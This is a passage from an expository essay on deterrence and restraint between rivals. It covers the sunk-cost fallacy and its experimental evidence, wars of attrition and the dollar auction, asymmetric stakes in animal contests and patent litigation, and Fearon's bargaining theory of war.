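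Massote and colleagues suggest that the causation is reversed. Where an animal that loses or flees will hardly reproduce, it must fight any rival it meets, and weapons evolve because so much depends on winning. This agrees with Enquist and Leimar and points to a limit on deterrence. An animal that walks away from its only mate loses its future reproduction as surely as one that dies fighting. The prospect of that loss cannot deter it from fighting, because R covers only what a side keeps by not fighting.

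The explanation is still tentative. The study inferred the cost of contests from the presence of weapons, and results varied widely between samples. The animals may simply be unable to judge an opponent during a fight. To settle the matter, biologists would need to know how many offspring winners and losers have over their lifetimes, which nobody has counted for most species.

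## Whether money already spent should count

The condition for restraint does not include what an asset originally cost. Admirals, managers and taxpayers often find this hard to accept. Their doubts are sometimes reasonable, because past spending can change what a side stands to gain or lose from now on. But people also let past spending influence them when it has no effect on those gains or losses.

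### Why the original price drops out

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) adapts an example from the economist Richard Thaler. A man wins a free ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy one for $12. Before they leave, a blizzard begins. The winner decides that the game is not worth going out in the snow, but the friend wants to go so that the $12 is not wasted. The $12 is gone whether or not the friend goes, so going makes the friend worse off if the discomfort of the blizzard outweighs the enjoyment of the game.

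Larrick (1990) suggests a test for such cases. A person who would turn down a free ticket offered on the day of the game should suspect that only the money already spent is making them want to go. Steele (1996), in *Nozick on Sunk Costs*, defends the rule against the philosopher Robert Nozick and traces it to opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. No choice still open to the friend would bring the $12 back, so it is not part of the cost of any of them.

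If an asset cost S, its owner ends up with pV − c − qR − S by attacking and −aq′R − S by waiting. Subtracting the same S from both payoffs doesn't change which is larger, whatever the size of S.

R does affect the comparison, and it can differ greatly between two assets with the same price. Suppose each asset cost 100, would cost 100 to replace and earns its owner 2 a month, but one takes a month to replace and the other takes five years. Their R values are then 102 and 220. In the earlier example, the expected gain from fighting was 40 and attacking added 0.34 to the risk of losing the asset. The right-hand side of the condition, 0.34 × R, is therefore about 35 for the first asset and 75 for the second, so the owner would attack if it risked losing the first asset but not the second.

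R can also be far below the original price. An owner who would not rebuild a destroyed asset loses only what it would still have earned. An expensive fortress that no longer guards anything has an R close to zero.

### How old spending changes what lies ahead

In 1980 the economist Avinash Dixit showed how a firm can use a sunk cost to keep a competitor out of its market. In an invented example, each unit of a product costs 10 to make, plus 30 for machinery. The price is 130 minus the total number of units all firms sell. A newcomer must also pay 420 to set up.

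If neither firm owned machinery yet, each would sell 30 units at a price of 70. The newcomer would earn 900 before its set-up cost of 420, so it would enter. But suppose the established firm buys machinery for 50 units beforehand. Making each of those units then costs it only a further 10, and it does best to make all 50 even if the newcomer enters. The newcomer could then sell only 20 units, at a price of 60, and would earn 400, which is less than its set-up cost, so it stays out. The established firm earns 2,000, compared with 900 if it had to share the market and 2,025 if nobody had threatened to enter.

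The machinery keeps the newcomer out only because the firm cannot get its money back. If the firm could resell the machines for what it paid, each unit it kept making would cost it 30 in lost resale value. It would therefore cut back to 30 units when the newcomer arrived, and the newcomer would know this.

The firm has reduced c, the cost of fighting in the condition for restraint. A navy does the same when it builds a fleet, because it has already bought the ships and need only expend coal, shells and lives to fight. But sunk capacity commits a navy to fight less reliably than it commits a firm, because the navy may lose its ships in battle, whereas a price war leaves the firm's machines intact.

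McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that people often have good reason to take sunk costs into account, because past spending reveals information, affects reputation, and uses up limited money and time. Limits on money bear directly on R. A state that has borrowed all it can to build a fleet has more to lose in battle than a rival with an identical fleet and good credit, because only the rival could soon build another.

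Sargent and Gross, in *Parental investment decision rules and the Concorde fallacy*, accept that an animal parent should care for its young according to the benefits it can expect, not what it has already invested. But they point out that the two are hard to separate if reproduction reduces a parent's ability to breed again. A parent worn out by its present brood can expect fewer broods later, so the present one is worth defending more fiercely.

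Past spending can also be a reason to stop. If a project has used up its whole budget and is half finished, its owner has learned that the rest will probably cost about as much again.

Protecting a reputation can also be a reason to continue a failing project, though a less comfortable one. In Kanodia (1989), managers know more about their own ability than their employers do. Because others judge that ability by a manager's actions and their results, a manager may rationally keep a bad project going to avoid looking incompetent. The philosopher Doody makes a more sympathetic case, arguing that people want others to accept them as teammates, so they can reasonably act in ways that let them tell a plausible story about their past in which nothing went badly wrong. A damaged reputation is a future harm, so it belongs in the calculation. But the manager's reputation is protected while the company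 pays for the project. Similarly, prolonging a hopeless war to protect ministers' standing may be rational for the ministers even though it is very bad for the country.

### Do people honour sunk costs anyway?

Arkes and Blumer tested this at the Ohio University Theater in 1982. The first 60 people who came to buy a season ticket were randomly assigned to pay the full $15, get $2 off or get $7 off. The researchers left out six people who had bought tickets as couples and counted the others' colour-coded ticket stubs after every play.

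| Price paid | People | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In the first half of the theater season, people who had paid full price used more tickets than people who had paid less. All of them could see the same plays, so by the standard argument the price should have made no difference. The effect disappeared in the second half.

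This famous result rests on limited evidence. The groups were small, and the differences were statistically significant on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, but would not have been on the usual two-tailed test. A $7 discount reduced attendance no more than a $2 discount did, which is odd if people were responding to how much they had spent.

Arkes and Blumer got much larger effects from hypothetical questions. They asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million on developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, another firm brought out a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the money. In another version, the company had spent nothing and an employee suggested putting $1 million into such a plane; 10 of 60 students were in favour. Students who read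 the first version also gave the plane a better chance of financial success, 41% on average against 34%.

Conlon (1993) objected that research of this kind does not separate the effect of money already spent from the effect of being close to completion. A project that has absorbed a lot of money is usually also nearly finished, and people may like to finish things. Finishing can also be sensible, since paying for the last tenth of a plane yields a whole plane, although in this story nobody was likely to want the plane.

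Researchers have since repeated the theatre experiment's design in other settings, with mixed results. *Tuition Fees as a Commitment Device* (Ketel, Linde and colleagues, 2014) reviews three field trials in poorer countries. In Zambia, researchers offered about 1,000 households a water purifier at random prices, then gave those that agreed to buy a surprise discount. Households that ended up paying more were no more likely to use it. A trial of mosquito nets in Kenya also found no significant effect. In Ecuador, children who got free school uniforms attended school less, as the sunk-cost effect would predict. The purifiers and nets cost less than a dollar and the uniforms nearly $25, so the difference in price may explain the different results.

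Ketel and colleagues ran a trial with Dutch university students who had signed up for extra tutorials at €60 to €75. When the students came to pay, each picked a sealed envelope containing a discount that covered the full price, all but €10 of it, only €10 of it, or none of it. Across 339 observations, the price had little effect on attendance. It did affect attendance among the 45% of students whom the researchers classed as prone to the sunk-cost effect, based on whether they would finish a bottle of juice they disliked and whether their answer depended on its price.

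People honour sunk costs more consistently in imagined situations than in real ones. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated an earlier study with 821 Americans. Both money and time already spent swayed participants' choices between projects, though the original study had found almost no effect for time. In *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, Zhu and Feldman repeated three older studies with 659 people and got the same result in two. In one of these, participants rated avoiding waste as their most important reason.

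One team found that the same people honoured sunk costs in hypothetical stories but did the reverse when they made actual decisions in an experiment. The tendency to honour sunk costs probably exists, but it varies from person to person and is weaker than hypothetical questions suggest, so a particular admiral or chief executive may not have it.

### Responsibility for a failing choice

If past spending sways people because they want to have been right, it should most sway whoever made the decision. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested this with 240 business students who played a company's finance director. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for development, while others read that somebody else had chosen. All of them then learned whether the chosen division had done well or badly and divided another $20 million between the two. Students gave the most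 to the chosen division when it had done badly and they had picked it themselves.

The finding became a classic, known as *escalation of commitment*. But Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) could not reproduce it in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*. Their 365 participants put more money into whichever product was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. The researchers had left out a step in which Staw made the students responsible for the first choice write a short justification of it. People who have just defended a decision in writing may find it harder to abandon. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw.

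Replacing the person in charge may not stop past spending from influencing decisions. Białek and colleagues mention work on an "interpersonal" sunk-cost effect, in which people kept eating a bland cake because someone else had put effort into baking it. A new minister could similarly feel bound by a predecessor's spending on a fleet.

### Wasps and the Concorde fallacy

Biologists call this error the *Concorde fallacy*, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept building when they knew it would lose money. According to Curio (1987), the builders argued that stopping would waste the millions they had already spent. Curio thought a similar sentiment prolonged the Vietnam War, when Americans said their soldiers must not have died in vain. Coleman and Gross (1991) trace the comparison to Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle, who used it to criticise the theory that animal parents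 act to avoid wasting past investment.

Dawkins then came across an animal that seemed to commit the fallacy, the great golden digger wasp, while studying it with Brockmann (Dawkins and Brockmann 1980). A female stocks a burrow with katydids, a kind of bush cricket, as food for her young, and sometimes two females stock the same burrow and fight over it. Coleman and Gross (1992) describe a burrow with five katydids, two from one wasp and three from the other. The winner gets all five, so if only future gains counted, the two should fight equally hard. Yet *Maternal Investment, Female Rivalry, and a Fallacy* (Fagerström 1982) describes how the wasp that has invested less is more likely to give up.

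Dawkins came to think that the behaviour was the best a wasp could do under certain constraints. If she cannot tell how full a burrow is, the number of katydids she has brought is a reasonable guide to its value. She would then be using past investment to estimate future value, and would go wrong only when another wasp had also been stocking the burrow.

*Mnemonomics* (2011) suggests that limited memory explains the sunk-cost bias. Someone who has forgotten why they began a project can still infer that they would not have spent so much on it without a good reason. This rule of thumb usually works, but it fails when circumstances have changed since the money was spent. A navy that bought battleships before submarines became dangerous should not judge their present worth by their price.

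### Contests that cost more the longer they last

So far, the spending has come before the contest. In a *war of attrition*, both sides pay for as long as the contest lasts, and the one that holds out longer wins. *Single Equalizer Strategy with no Information Transfer for Conflict Escalation* (Engel and Feigel, 2018) sets out the usual model. If the prize is worth V and holding out for time t costs g(t), the winner ends up with V − g(t) and the loser with −g(t).

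Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each side and each pays 1 a day. Staying for another day is worthwhile if the rival has at least a 1% chance of giving up that day. In one equilibrium, each side has a 1% chance of giving up every day, so neither gains by being more or less stubborn. The contest then lasts 50 days on average and costs each side 50, which leaves the winner 50 ahead and the loser 50 behind. On average, the two sides together spend as much as the prize is worth, and each can expect to break even. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) proves the same result for a wide class of contests between equals in which neither side can recover its effort.

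About one contest in seven lasts more than 100 days, so even the winner pays more than the prize is worth. This can happen without either side committing the sunk-cost fallacy. On day 80, each side has spent 80 that it cannot recover, and it faces the same choice as on the first day, whether to pay 1 for a 1% chance of winning 100. Ignoring sunk costs would have kept the football fan out of the blizzard, but it gives neither side here a reason to quit. If they also treated past spending as a reason to continue, they would presumably stay even longer.

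The model has other solutions, including ones in which one side is certain that the other will never quit and so does best to leave at once. Betto and Thomas show that the model has a single solution once each side sees some chance that its rival is the type that never yields. That possibility gives even a reasonable side a motive to look stubborn.

Real fights fit the model only roughly. Male bowl and doily spiders grapple over access to a female's web until one flees or is severely injured. If the cost of fighting rises at a steady rate, fight lengths should follow an exponential curve, with many short fights and ever fewer long ones. Fights between spiders of the same size do not follow this curve. Engel and Feigel say that either the spiders are assessing each other or the cost does not rise steadily, and their analysis favours the second explanation.

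The economist Martin Shubik turned the same trap into a parlour game, the *dollar auction*, in 1971. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing. Suppose Ann has bid 95 cents and Bob 90. If Bob stops, he loses 90 cents. If he bids a dollar and Ann stops, he breaks even. But once he bids a dollar, Ann stands to lose 95 cents, so she may bid $1.05, since she would lose only 5 cents if Bob then stopped.

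Each new bid adds 10 cents to what the bidder must pay, for a chance of winning a dollar. Bidding again makes sense whenever the other person is more than 10% likely to stop, whether the bidding has reached 50 cents or $5. The time to be careful is before the first bid, when no cost is sunk and a bidder can still weigh all of it against the prize. After that, Ann and Bob would both gain at any point by agreeing to stop and share the dollar, but neither gains by stopping alone.

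Mutual restraint can turn into a war of attrition too. Fleets that stay in harbour still need crews, coal and repairs, so a standoff may slowly exhaust both countries even though it saves their ships. Each side then has a reason to hold out a little longer in case the other gives way.

### Guarding an asset or justifying it

The theatregoers who had paid full price used their tickets. This suggests that attachment to past spending makes owners want to use what they bought, rather than protect it as a government would by keeping an expensive fleet in port for fear of losing it.

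The earlier side with an R of 200 held back. If its leaders would feel the loss of the asset as 50 worse than it really is, the right-hand side of the condition rises from 68 to 85 and they become more cautious. If they instead feel that leaving the asset unused is itself a loss of 30, fighting looks better by that amount, so the left-hand side rises from 40 to 70 and they attack. Feeling the loss of the asset more strongly works like a larger R, so it is not always safe either.

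Which kind prevails depends largely on what the owner would count as waste. *Rationalising the past* describes how people choose what to do now so that an earlier choice will turn out to have been right. A theatre ticket was a good purchase only if its owner goes to the play, but a fleet that serves its purpose by existing was a good purchase even if it never fights. The British could point to the blockade as proof that the Grand Fleet was worth its price even while it lay at anchor. German admirals had much less to show for their fleet, and they may have planned their October 1918 attack partly for that reason and partly because they were about to lose the ships anyway. Owners should also feel a stronger urge to use an asset that earns nothing while idle, such as an AI company's data centre, though using it need not mean attacking anyone.

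Who has to answer for the money also matters. If the ships stay in port, an official who promised victory when asking for them has more to explain than one who promised security. Staw's results suggest that officials with more to explain would be the most tempted to act, but the failed replication makes this uncertain.

The experiments are better evidence of the urge to use things than of the urge to protect them. Arkes and Blumer's theatre subscribers and the Dutch students did not put their tickets or tutorials at risk by attending. None of them had to choose, as Jellicoe and Scheer did, between risking something expensive and leaving it idle.

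## What changes when one side has more to lose

Jellicoe and Scheer faced different choices, because Britain would have suffered far more from losing its fleet than Germany would have from losing its own. Rivals can differ in what they have spent, what they could lose and what they could win. Each of these affects the decision to attack differently, though people often lump them together by saying that one side has "more at stake".

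A difference in past spending matters only if it has changed future conditions, such as the cost of fighting or the ability to borrow for a replacement. In the condition for restraint, a difference in what the sides could lose changes R, on the right, and a difference in what they could win changes V, on the left. In the running example, where a side sees a one-in-ten chance of attack, the side with an R of 200 holds back as long as the prize is worth no more than 156 to it. If it valued the prize at 200, its expected gain from fighting would be 90 against an added risk of 68, and it would attack.

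In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) divide the differences between animal opponents into three kinds: those in payoff, those in fighting ability, and those that affect neither, such as which animal arrived first. An animal that has explored a territory, settled its boundaries and built a nest there has more to lose by retreating than an intruder does. Maynard Smith and Parker treat this as equivalent to having more to gain by winning.

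A loss from fighting is part of R and is a reason for restraint. A loss from giving way adds to V, because winning would avoid it, and is a reason to fight. The two are equivalent when the loser of a fight gives up the thing in dispute. They differ for a battle fleet, which its owner can lose by fighting even though nobody has demanded it.

### A rival with little at risk

Suppose a side with an R of 200 faces a rival with an R of 50, and the other figures stay the same. The expected gain from fighting is still 40 for each, but the added risk is 68 for the first side and only 17 for its rival, so the first side holds back and the rival attacks. With these figures, a side attacks if its R is below about 118.

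Restraint can fail on both sides when only one has little at risk. The side with more to lose can work out that its rival will attack. When it does, its estimate of *a*, the probability of attack, rises towards 1. If it is certain of the attack, waiting is worth −120 to it and striking first is worth −40, so it strikes first, even though it would have preferred peace, which was worth 0.

Merely suspecting that a rival has little to lose can give the cautious side reason to strike first. Suppose it cannot tell whether its rival's R is 50 or 200. It expects a certain attack if R is 50 and a 10% chance of attack if R is 200. It does better by striking first once it thinks there is more than about a 26% chance that R is 50. A rival with a lot to lose is therefore safer if the other side can see how much it has to lose.

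A small R does not always lead to an attack. In 1916 the German High Seas Fleet had less at risk than the British, but it held back because it was unlikely to win a battle. A well-protected asset, such as a fleet in harbour, also gives its owner no reason to strike first, although the rival may still attack.

### Who holds out longer

Inequality has stranger effects in a war of attrition. In the earlier example, each side had a cost of 1 a day and valued the prize at 100. Suppose one side now values the prize at only 50. It would be in the same position if it valued the prize at 100 but had a cost of 2 a day, because only the ratio of value to cost matters.

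If both sides quit at random, the keener side surprisingly loses about two contests in three. Each side has to quit just often enough to make it worthwhile for the other to stay. The side that values the prize at 50 stays only if its rival has a 2% chance of quitting each day, while the keener side needs only a 1% chance, so the keener side quits twice as fast. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls this equilibrium "quirky". Earlier theorists, whom Myatt cites, found it troubling and suggested that the weaker side should concede immediately.

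In other equilibria, one side always stays and the other leaves at once, and either side can be the one that stays. Maynard Smith and Parker called the outcome "common-sense" when the keener side stays and "paradoxical" when the other does. With values of 100 and 50, the paradoxical outcome requires the less keen side to be ready to lose more than 75 over something worth 50 to it, though it never has to because its rival always leaves. Maynard Smith and Parker thought paradoxical outcomes unlikely in nature, since a population that started by ignoring the difference in value would evolve towards the common-sense outcome.

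When each side knows only its own value, there is a range of solutions. In *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that one group can be aggressive and another passive even if they differ only in something irrelevant, such as colour. They suggested that pecking orders might arise this way, with an occasional serious challenge from below.

Theorists usually narrow the range of outcomes by assuming a small chance, say 1%, that each side is stubborn and will never quit. The longer a side stays, the more likely it is to be stubborn. An ordinary keener side would quit at 2% a day, so about 230 days of staying would prove it stubborn. The less keen side quits at 1% a day and would need about 460 days. But an ordinary side leaves as soon as it is sure that its rival is stubborn, and in equilibrium both must reach that point together. This requires the less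 keen side to give up at the very start 90% of the time, or 99% of the time if the chance of stubbornness is one in 10,000. The common-sense outcome returns because the keener side's faster quitting rate makes its staying more convincing.

*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) shows that the same assumption leads to a contest between identical sides in which neither has an advantage. But Myatt found that a small difference in how strong the two sides seem can decide the outcome. If neither knows the other's value, the side that seems weaker leaves almost at once, even if it values the prize more. This holds strictly only when the chance that a side is stubborn is tiny. When the chance is larger, the side that seems weaker leaves quickly but not instantly, and sides that seem nearly equal do fight.

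In a later version, *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025), strength depends on how likely a side is to have a very high value, so greater uncertainty about a side tends to make it stronger in a contest of endurance. Uncertainty was dangerous in the first-strike example, however, because the cautious side attacked when it could not tell what its rival had to lose.

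Inequality can also keep one side out of the contest. Betto and Thomas model two competitors who invest to outlast each other, as technology companies or Cold War powers might. In their example, a competitor half as strong as its rival invests nothing half the time.

A reputation for caring a great deal is less useful when both sides would share the benefit. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2026) studies contests over who will provide something that helps everyone, such as order on a common border. The other players expect whoever seems to value it most to provide it soon, so they wait, and that player ends up providing it earlier. Two rivals in a standoff may be competing over disputed territory while each also waits for the other to restore order. The side that seems to care more could win the territory and still bear most of the burden of restoring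 order.

### Owners, intruders and a butterfly

Animals can avoid fights if they let ownership decide who gets the prize. In the Hawk-Dove example, with a prize worth 40 and an injury that loses 100, animals that mixed the two strategies averaged 12. If every animal instead fights when it is the owner and gives way when it is the intruder, a strategy Maynard Smith and Parker called "Bourgeois", nobody gets hurt. Each animal then averages 20, provided it is the owner half the time. A newcomer that always fights averages only 5, because it wins 40 as an owner but loses 30 on average as an intruder. One that always gives way to a fighter averages 10.

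The arithmetic works equally well if intruders always win. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, add that either convention is stable only if the fight that animals hold in reserve is damaging enough. Such a convention depends on deterrence, even if observers never see a fight.

The zoologist Nick Davies found the best-known evidence for such a convention in the summer of 1976, without knowing the theory. He spent just over a month in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, watching male speckled wood butterflies, which perch in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and wait for females. When a second male came down from the treetops, the two flew in a brief spiral and the owner always returned to the patch.

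Davies then caught owners and kept them in the net until another male had moved in. In an interview with Sridhar (2018, *Revisiting Davies 1978*), he said that when he released the old owner, the newcomer won every time, even if it had been there for only a minute or two. He had expected the reverse. Owners released onto empty patches quickly took them back, which suggested that the net had not harmed them. The butterflies seemed to follow a rule that the current resident wins.

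Later work did not support this interpretation. Leimar and McNamara describe field observations in which an owner that had left voluntarily usually won its patch back from the male that replaced it. In *Residency effects in animal contests*, Kemp and Wiklund (2004) ran experiments on two populations and ruled out both an arbitrary convention and the rival theory that the male warmed by the sun wins. They think that more aggressive males end up as residents and that winning makes them more likely to win again.

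Other studies also point to real differences between the contestants. In *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly*, more active males tended to win, while age and body shape made little difference. Leimar and McNamara report that, in an outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near a patch held out longer for it. The coloured felt-tip pen Davies used to mark his butterflies may also have affected which males won, and he regrets not checking. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* mentions a later study in which males with a red spot beat males with a green one more often than not.

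Davies now says that he was too quick to accept an arbitrary rule. He thinks intruders left because another patch would soon be free, and he compares the patches to seats on a bus. The patches were worth having. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, found that residents got about twice as many matings as non-residents in an enclosure with a single sunny patch. But most males in Wytham Woods eventually got a patch, so an intruder gave up little by leaving.

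A rule of respecting ownership can undermine itself where territories last a long time. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, imagined a population in which only owners breed and vacancies are rare. If everyone respects ownership, an animal without a territory will probably never breed, so it loses almost nothing by fighting for one, even if it dies. Grafen called this the "desperado effect". Deferring to older animals avoids the problem, because a young animal that gives way can expect to win when it is old.

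Grafen's argument helps explain why some rivals have a small R. Some own little, but others have lost their stake in peace because the existing arrangement always goes against them. A settlement that gives the weaker side nothing to look forward to lowers that side's R and makes the stronger side less safe.

### Patents as weapons between companies

Differences in exposure are easy to see among technology companies. A patent lets its holder sue anyone who uses an invention without permission, and a court can award damages or ban the product. A phone maker can sue a competitor, but its own phones may well use something the competitor has patented. Both have sales to lose, so they often have reason to hold back, settle, or sign a cross-license that lets each use the other's patents.

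Motorola's phone business sued Apple in 2010 and Apple countersued, according to Kopytoff's *Apple and Google make peace in their long running patent fight* (2014). Google, whose Android software competes with the iPhone's, bought that business in 2012. It gained about 17,000 patents and then stepped up its patent enforcement, according to Pinsent Masons' *Apple and Google call patent dispute truce*. By May 2014 the two companies were fighting about 20 suits in the United States and Germany, iClarified reported. On 16 May they announced that they would drop all of them.

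Apple and Google did not sign a cross-license when they dropped their patent suits. They dismissed the suits without prejudice, as Latin Post's *Apple Inc vs Google Patent Disputes Dropped* (2014) notes, which left each free to bring its claims again, much as two armed states can stop fighting without disarming.

Apple and Google may have had reasons for the truce besides fear of each other's patents. The suits had been expensive, and Google was already selling the Motorola business to Lenovo, so it had less interest in continuing Motorola's fight. The truce also did not end Apple's litigation against Samsung, another phone maker with a great deal to lose. Companies that are vulnerable to each other's patents have a reason to stop fighting, but they can litigate for years first.

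A *non-practicing entity* owns patents and makes its money mainly by licensing them. It sells no products, so a countersuit has no sales to threaten. Its R is close to zero, so it can sue whenever it expects to win more than the suit costs. Iran was in a similar position in the data-centre attacks of 2026 because it had few data centres of its own to lose.

Such companies file most American high-tech patent suits. In 2014, the year of the truce, their share was 83%, compared with 18% in healthcare and 27% in other industries, according to Insurance Journal (2015). Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* puts their high-tech share at 88% in 2024 and 90.3% in 2025. All these figures come from Unified Patents, which has an interest in the subject because it is a group of technology companies that pool resources to fend off patent claims.

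The figures fit the idea that exposure restrains product makers, but they do not prove it. Non-practicing entities would sue often anyway, because licensing is their business. Counts of lawsuits also leave out the threats that product makers settle privately. And in healthcare, companies other than non-practicing entities filed 82% of the suits in 2014, so having products to sell did not prevent litigation there. In many drug cases, the maker of an original medicine sues a firm that wants to sell a cheap copy, even though the original maker usually has far more to lose.

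A non-practicing entity can also lose the patent itself. Defendants can ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the US patent office, to cancel it. According to Unified Patents, 70.3% of high-tech challenges there in 2025 targeted non-practicing entities, up from 63.5% the year before. A company that depends on a few patents may therefore have a larger R than it seems to. But this threat has become harder to use. Petitions to the board fell as the patent office limited one kind of review, according to RPX's *Q4 in Review* (2026). Lawsuits by both non-practicing entities and product makers rose in 2025 for the second year in a row.

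### When the side with more to lose fights harder

Political scientists who study deterrence argue that the balance of interests often decides a dispute. The side that cares more about the outcome will usually run greater risks, and a rival that knows this may back off. On this view, having a great deal to lose can make a side dangerous to challenge rather than cautious, as the drug makers illustrate.

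Suppose a rival demands the asset instead of trying to destroy it. If the owner gives way, it loses the asset for certain. If it resists, it bears a cost of 10 and still has a 60% chance of losing the asset. Before the cost of fighting, resisting therefore saves 40% of R on average, which is 20 for an owner with an R of 50 and 80 for one with an R of 200. Both resist at a cost of 10, but the first would give way if fighting cost more than 20, and the second only if it cost more than 80.

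Such determination can restore restraint. The rival with an R of 50 attacked because it had an even chance of winning. If it expected harder resistance to cut that chance to 25%, its expected gain would fall from 40 to 15. That is less than the 17 it would risk by attacking, so it would hold back. But the rival has to recognise the owner's determination before the owner, fearing an attack, strikes first.

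In the wars in Algeria and Vietnam, the side with far fewer resources was fighting for its political existence, while France and the United States could survive a defeat, and both eventually withdrew. The outcomes fit the balance of interests, although the burden of the wars and opposition at home also mattered. A government that can survive defeat is more likely to give in to such pressures.

A defender may have an advantage even when both sides value the prize equally. In another of Betto and Thomas's models, an attacker damages the territory it is trying to take, so the harder it fights, the less it stands to win. If the damage at least equals what the attacker spends to inflict it, and attacking costs at least as much as defending, the attacker wins less than a third of the time.

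The same asset can make its owner cautious in one dispute and determined in another. After September 1916 the Admiralty would have risked the Grand Fleet to stop an invasion, because Britain could have lost the war by holding it back, but not to stop a short raid on a coastal town. Scheer could therefore still plan such raids on Britain, even though it had far more at stake than Germany.

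## What a drawn fight teaches, and whether the peace after it lasts

The calculations so far have assumed that a side's chance of winning is known. Real rivals have to estimate it, and both can overestimate their own chances. A fight may then correct their estimates. Political scientists use this idea to explain why wars start and stop, and their theory implies that a draw should calm both sides. But a draw also leaves the quarrel unsettled and gives each side practice in fighting the other.

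### Why rivals fight when a deal would be cheaper

In the condition for restraint, a side can attack or wait. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, considered a third choice, settling. War harms both sides, so if they could foresee its result, both would do better to agree to that result without fighting. Fearon asked what prevents them from reaching such an agreement.

In Fearon's example, two players have to divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each player, so neither should accept less than that. Any split that gives each player more than $30 is better for both than fighting. Fearon calls these splits the *bargaining range*. Its width is the two sides' combined cost of war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

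The argument assumes that the players can divide the prize and do not enjoy gambling. Fearon thinks most international disputes come close enough to meeting these assumptions. Princes used to buy and sell land, and the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. A throne is harder to share. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over who should be king of Spain, and probably nobody proposed that the candidates alternate. Fearon attributes that more to custom and domestic politics than to a throne being impossible to share.

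Optimism about winning can leave rivals with no settlement that both prefer to war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". If both of Fearon's players are sure they will win, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

The table shows a less extreme case, with a prize of 100 and a war that costs each side 10. The least a side will accept is its estimated chance of winning times 100, minus 10.

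| | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fight | 0.70 | 0.60 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| After a draw | 0.55 | 0.50 | 45 | 40 | 15 |

Before the fight, the two sides want at least 110 between them, so no deal exists. After the draw, they want at least 85, and any share for A between 45 and 60 would suit both. They still disagree slightly about their chances, since their estimates add up to 1.05 and the true chances can only add up to 1. But the combined cost of fighting is 20% of the prize, so a deal exists as long as the estimates total no more than 1.2.

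A large replacement loss makes this sort of disagreement much less dangerous. Suppose each side also has an asset with an R of 200 and a 40% chance of losing it in the war. That adds 80 to each side's expected cost. Even if both were certain of victory, each would value the war at only 10, so both would prefer almost any division of the prize. If rivals with this much at risk still fight, optimism about victory cannot be the only reason. They may think their assets are safer than they are, or expect the other side to attack first.

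### Why they cannot simply compare notes

Two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon argues that rational rivals disagree only when each knows something the other does not. Leaders can also disagree because patriotism clouds their judgment or the problem is too complex for them, but Fearon treats those as lapses from full rationality.

A side that knows it is strong would like to win concessions without a war by saying so, but a weak side would say the same thing, so the rival has little reason to believe either. Proving an advantage can also destroy it. In 1916 Britain could have impressed the Germans by showing that it was reading their naval signals, but they would then have changed their codes.

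In *Causes of War*, a review of this literature, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) conclude that no bargaining procedure, even one designed by a mediator, can guarantee peace when each side has private information about the balance of power. A side may do best by demanding a lot and accepting some risk that the other will fight.

### How much one draw can teach

In *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, Slantchev (2003) modelled a war in which two rivals take turns making offers and fight a battle after each refusal. The war ends when one side accepts an offer or loses everything. One side doesn't know whether its rival is weak, moderately strong or very strong, and it learns from both the battles and the bargaining.

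A made-up example shows how slowly the uninformed side learns from evenly split battles. Suppose it would win 70% of battles against a weak rival, 50% against a moderate one and 30% against a strong one, and initially thinks the three are equally likely. After one victory and one defeat, the chance that the rival is moderate rises from 33% to only 37%. After five of each, it is 54%. Eight victories in ten battles would have made the side 84% sure that its rival was weak.

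A single drawn battle is weak evidence about who is stronger. Neither admiral could have learned much from Jutland about the next encounter, because the weather, the number of ships and the submarine threat might all be different.

Slantchev argues that offers can reveal more than battles. A weak side can bluff, but if it refuses a reasonable offer, it has to fight another battle and will probably do badly. In the 2003 model, the uninformed side opens with terms that only a weak rival would take. A moderately strong rival refuses and proposes something acceptable. The strongest rival makes a demand it knows the other side will reject, and fights again to prove its strength. Slantchev (2006) corrected this result in a note under the same title, after finding a mistake in the calculation of the uninformed side's beliefs.

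Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner published a related model in 2002. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium in a Stochastic Bargaining Model* (Slantchev 2002) describes it as one in which each battle uses up resources that a state both enjoys and needs for further fighting, and a state whose resources fall below a certain level is defeated. An attacker unsure of the defender's strength learns about it from the offers the defender rejects. Filson and Werner solved the model for a case with at most two battles, so it is of little use for understanding long wars.

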